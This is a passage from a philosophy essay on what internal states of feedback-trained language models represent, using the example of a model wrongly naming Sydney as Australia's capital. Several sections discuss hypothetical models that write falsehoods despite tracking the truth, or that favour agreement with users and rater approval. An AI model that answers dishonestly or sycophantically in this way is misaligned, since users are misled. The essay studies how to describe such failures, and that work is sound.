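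A belief also has many uses. The belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia can help someone answer a quiz question, address a letter or plan a visit to the parliament. Bergman suggests that the belief's content is the condition that makes all these uses succeed. A model's state could have just as many uses, which would be a reason to doubt that its content is a confident tone, because the right tone for a quiz answer doesn't help to address a letter. But if raters who believe the capital is Sydney judge the quiz answer, the address and the travel plan, their belief explains success in all three. Truth becomes a better candidate if some of the results don't depend on raters, for example if the letter has to arrive.

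This makes it hard to use Bergman's view to settle the question about models. The view is most plausible for simple states like the frog's, which link one kind of stimulus to one kind of action. But people who call a chatbot mistaken or dishonest are usually treating its states as beliefs, and Bergman thinks beliefs have definite contents.

### Mistaken, dishonest or indifferent to truth

The sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false whatever any state inside the model represents. The contents of the states matter when we describe the model that wrote it:

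- The model is mistaken if a state that represents which answer is true favours "Sydney".
- It is a candidate for dishonesty if such a state favours "Canberra" and the model writes "Sydney" anyway. Many people would also require an intention to deceive.
- It is indifferent to truth if its choice of answer doesn't depend on any state that represents which answer is true.

Suppose a single state leads the model to write "Sydney", and it is indeterminate whether that state represents what is true or what raters believe. If it represents what is true, the model is mistaken, but if it represents what raters believe, the model has correctly identified the popular answer and is indifferent to whether that answer is true. An indeterminacy realist would have to say that each description is right in one respect but incomplete.

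Which description is right matters less for repairing the model than for what developers can tell users. Either way, developers know that the state followed raters' beliefs, and they could replace the misled raters' labels with checked ones. But they couldn't tell users that the model had made an honest mistake, because that implies that the state represented truth rather than popular opinion.

It is easier to argue that the model is dishonest if it has separate states, as some experiments suggest, but the argument still requires one of them to represent truth. If the state that favours "Canberra" represents only what reference books usually print, and the model gives a different answer, that answer conflicts with the reference books but not necessarily with anything the model represents as true.

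### Contents that match no human concept

An internal state shaped by human feedback might represent something other than truth, rater belief or surface cues. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's contents may be "partly or fully alien", because its training and its conditions for success are so unlike ours. A model might track whatever matters for prediction or reward without dividing the world into the categories people use.

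Suppose an answer scores two points if it matches reference works, one if it sounds confident and one if it agrees with the user, and a state becomes strong when the total reaches two. A hesitant true answer would trigger the state, and so would a confident falsehood that agreed with the user, but a confident falsehood that contradicted the user would not.

The state's content could be determinate even though English has no word for what these answers have in common. Researchers who tested only for truth, belief and tone might mistake the state for a poor truth detector or decide that its content was indeterminate. They could discover the pattern by changing one feature at a time. For example, making a hesitant, agreeable falsehood sound confident should switch the state on, but doing the same to a disagreeable one should not.

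If any strange content is allowed, however, someone can always describe a property shared by everything a state responds to and call it the content, so the state never counts as wrong. A theory that allows strange contents must therefore still allow for misrepresentation. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that it should help predict the effects of intervening on a state. On a selected-effects theory, the state's history must also support the content. In this example, reaching two points would have to explain why training strengthened the state. If raters rewarded only agreement, the points for matching reference works would help trigger the state but would not have contributed to its success.

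### Different states and different stages

A model could also have several contents even if each of its states has one determinate content. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that AI systems may need a more modular theory, in which different components get their contents from different histories. Many chatbots combine a language model with search tools and a memory, and the language model itself may contain one state that tracks facts and another that tracks what people like.

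This is different from saying that one state has two competing contents. A single state can also have two contents that don't compete. For example, what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations both describe a situation and direct a response to it. A model's state could similarly represent that an answer is true and direct later layers to write it. Truth and rater belief do compete, because both would describe the answer, and only one is correct on the misled-rater pairs.

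The contents might also depend on the stage of training. Besides their argument from ratings, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pretraining alone can sometimes give states functions that concern the world, at least in limited domains. A state might therefore get one function from predicting text and another from winning approval.

Suppose pretraining gives a truth-tracking state an influence of 1.0 on the model's answers, and ratings then increase it to 1.25. Four-fifths of the state's influence comes from pretraining, but the ratings are more recent. A theory that bases content on a state's origin would give more weight to how the state helped predict text. If content depends on recent selection instead, what matters is what has maintained the state since pretraining. In RLHF, this includes the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which tends to preserve the model's existing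 behaviour whether or not raters like it. The penalty might therefore explain why the state survived, but not give it a new function.

In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière went further and argued that a prompt could give a model temporary functions. In one experiment they discuss, a model saw a few colour words paired with the colours' numerical codes, then had to supply codes for other words. The examples set a standard that depends on the colours themselves, so a wrong code would be a misrepresentation. Such temporary functions are harder to fit into a selected-effects theory, because the prompt changes no weights and the model need not be rewarded for correct codes. If the argument works, though, a state's content could differ depending on whether the user asks for the capital of Australia or for the city most people would name.

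This kind of pluralism explains some falsehoods more clearly than indeterminacy does. For example, a model that tracks truth as a means to approval can write "Sydney" even though its state for truth and its state for common misconceptions are both accurate. The answer is false because of how the later layer uses those states.
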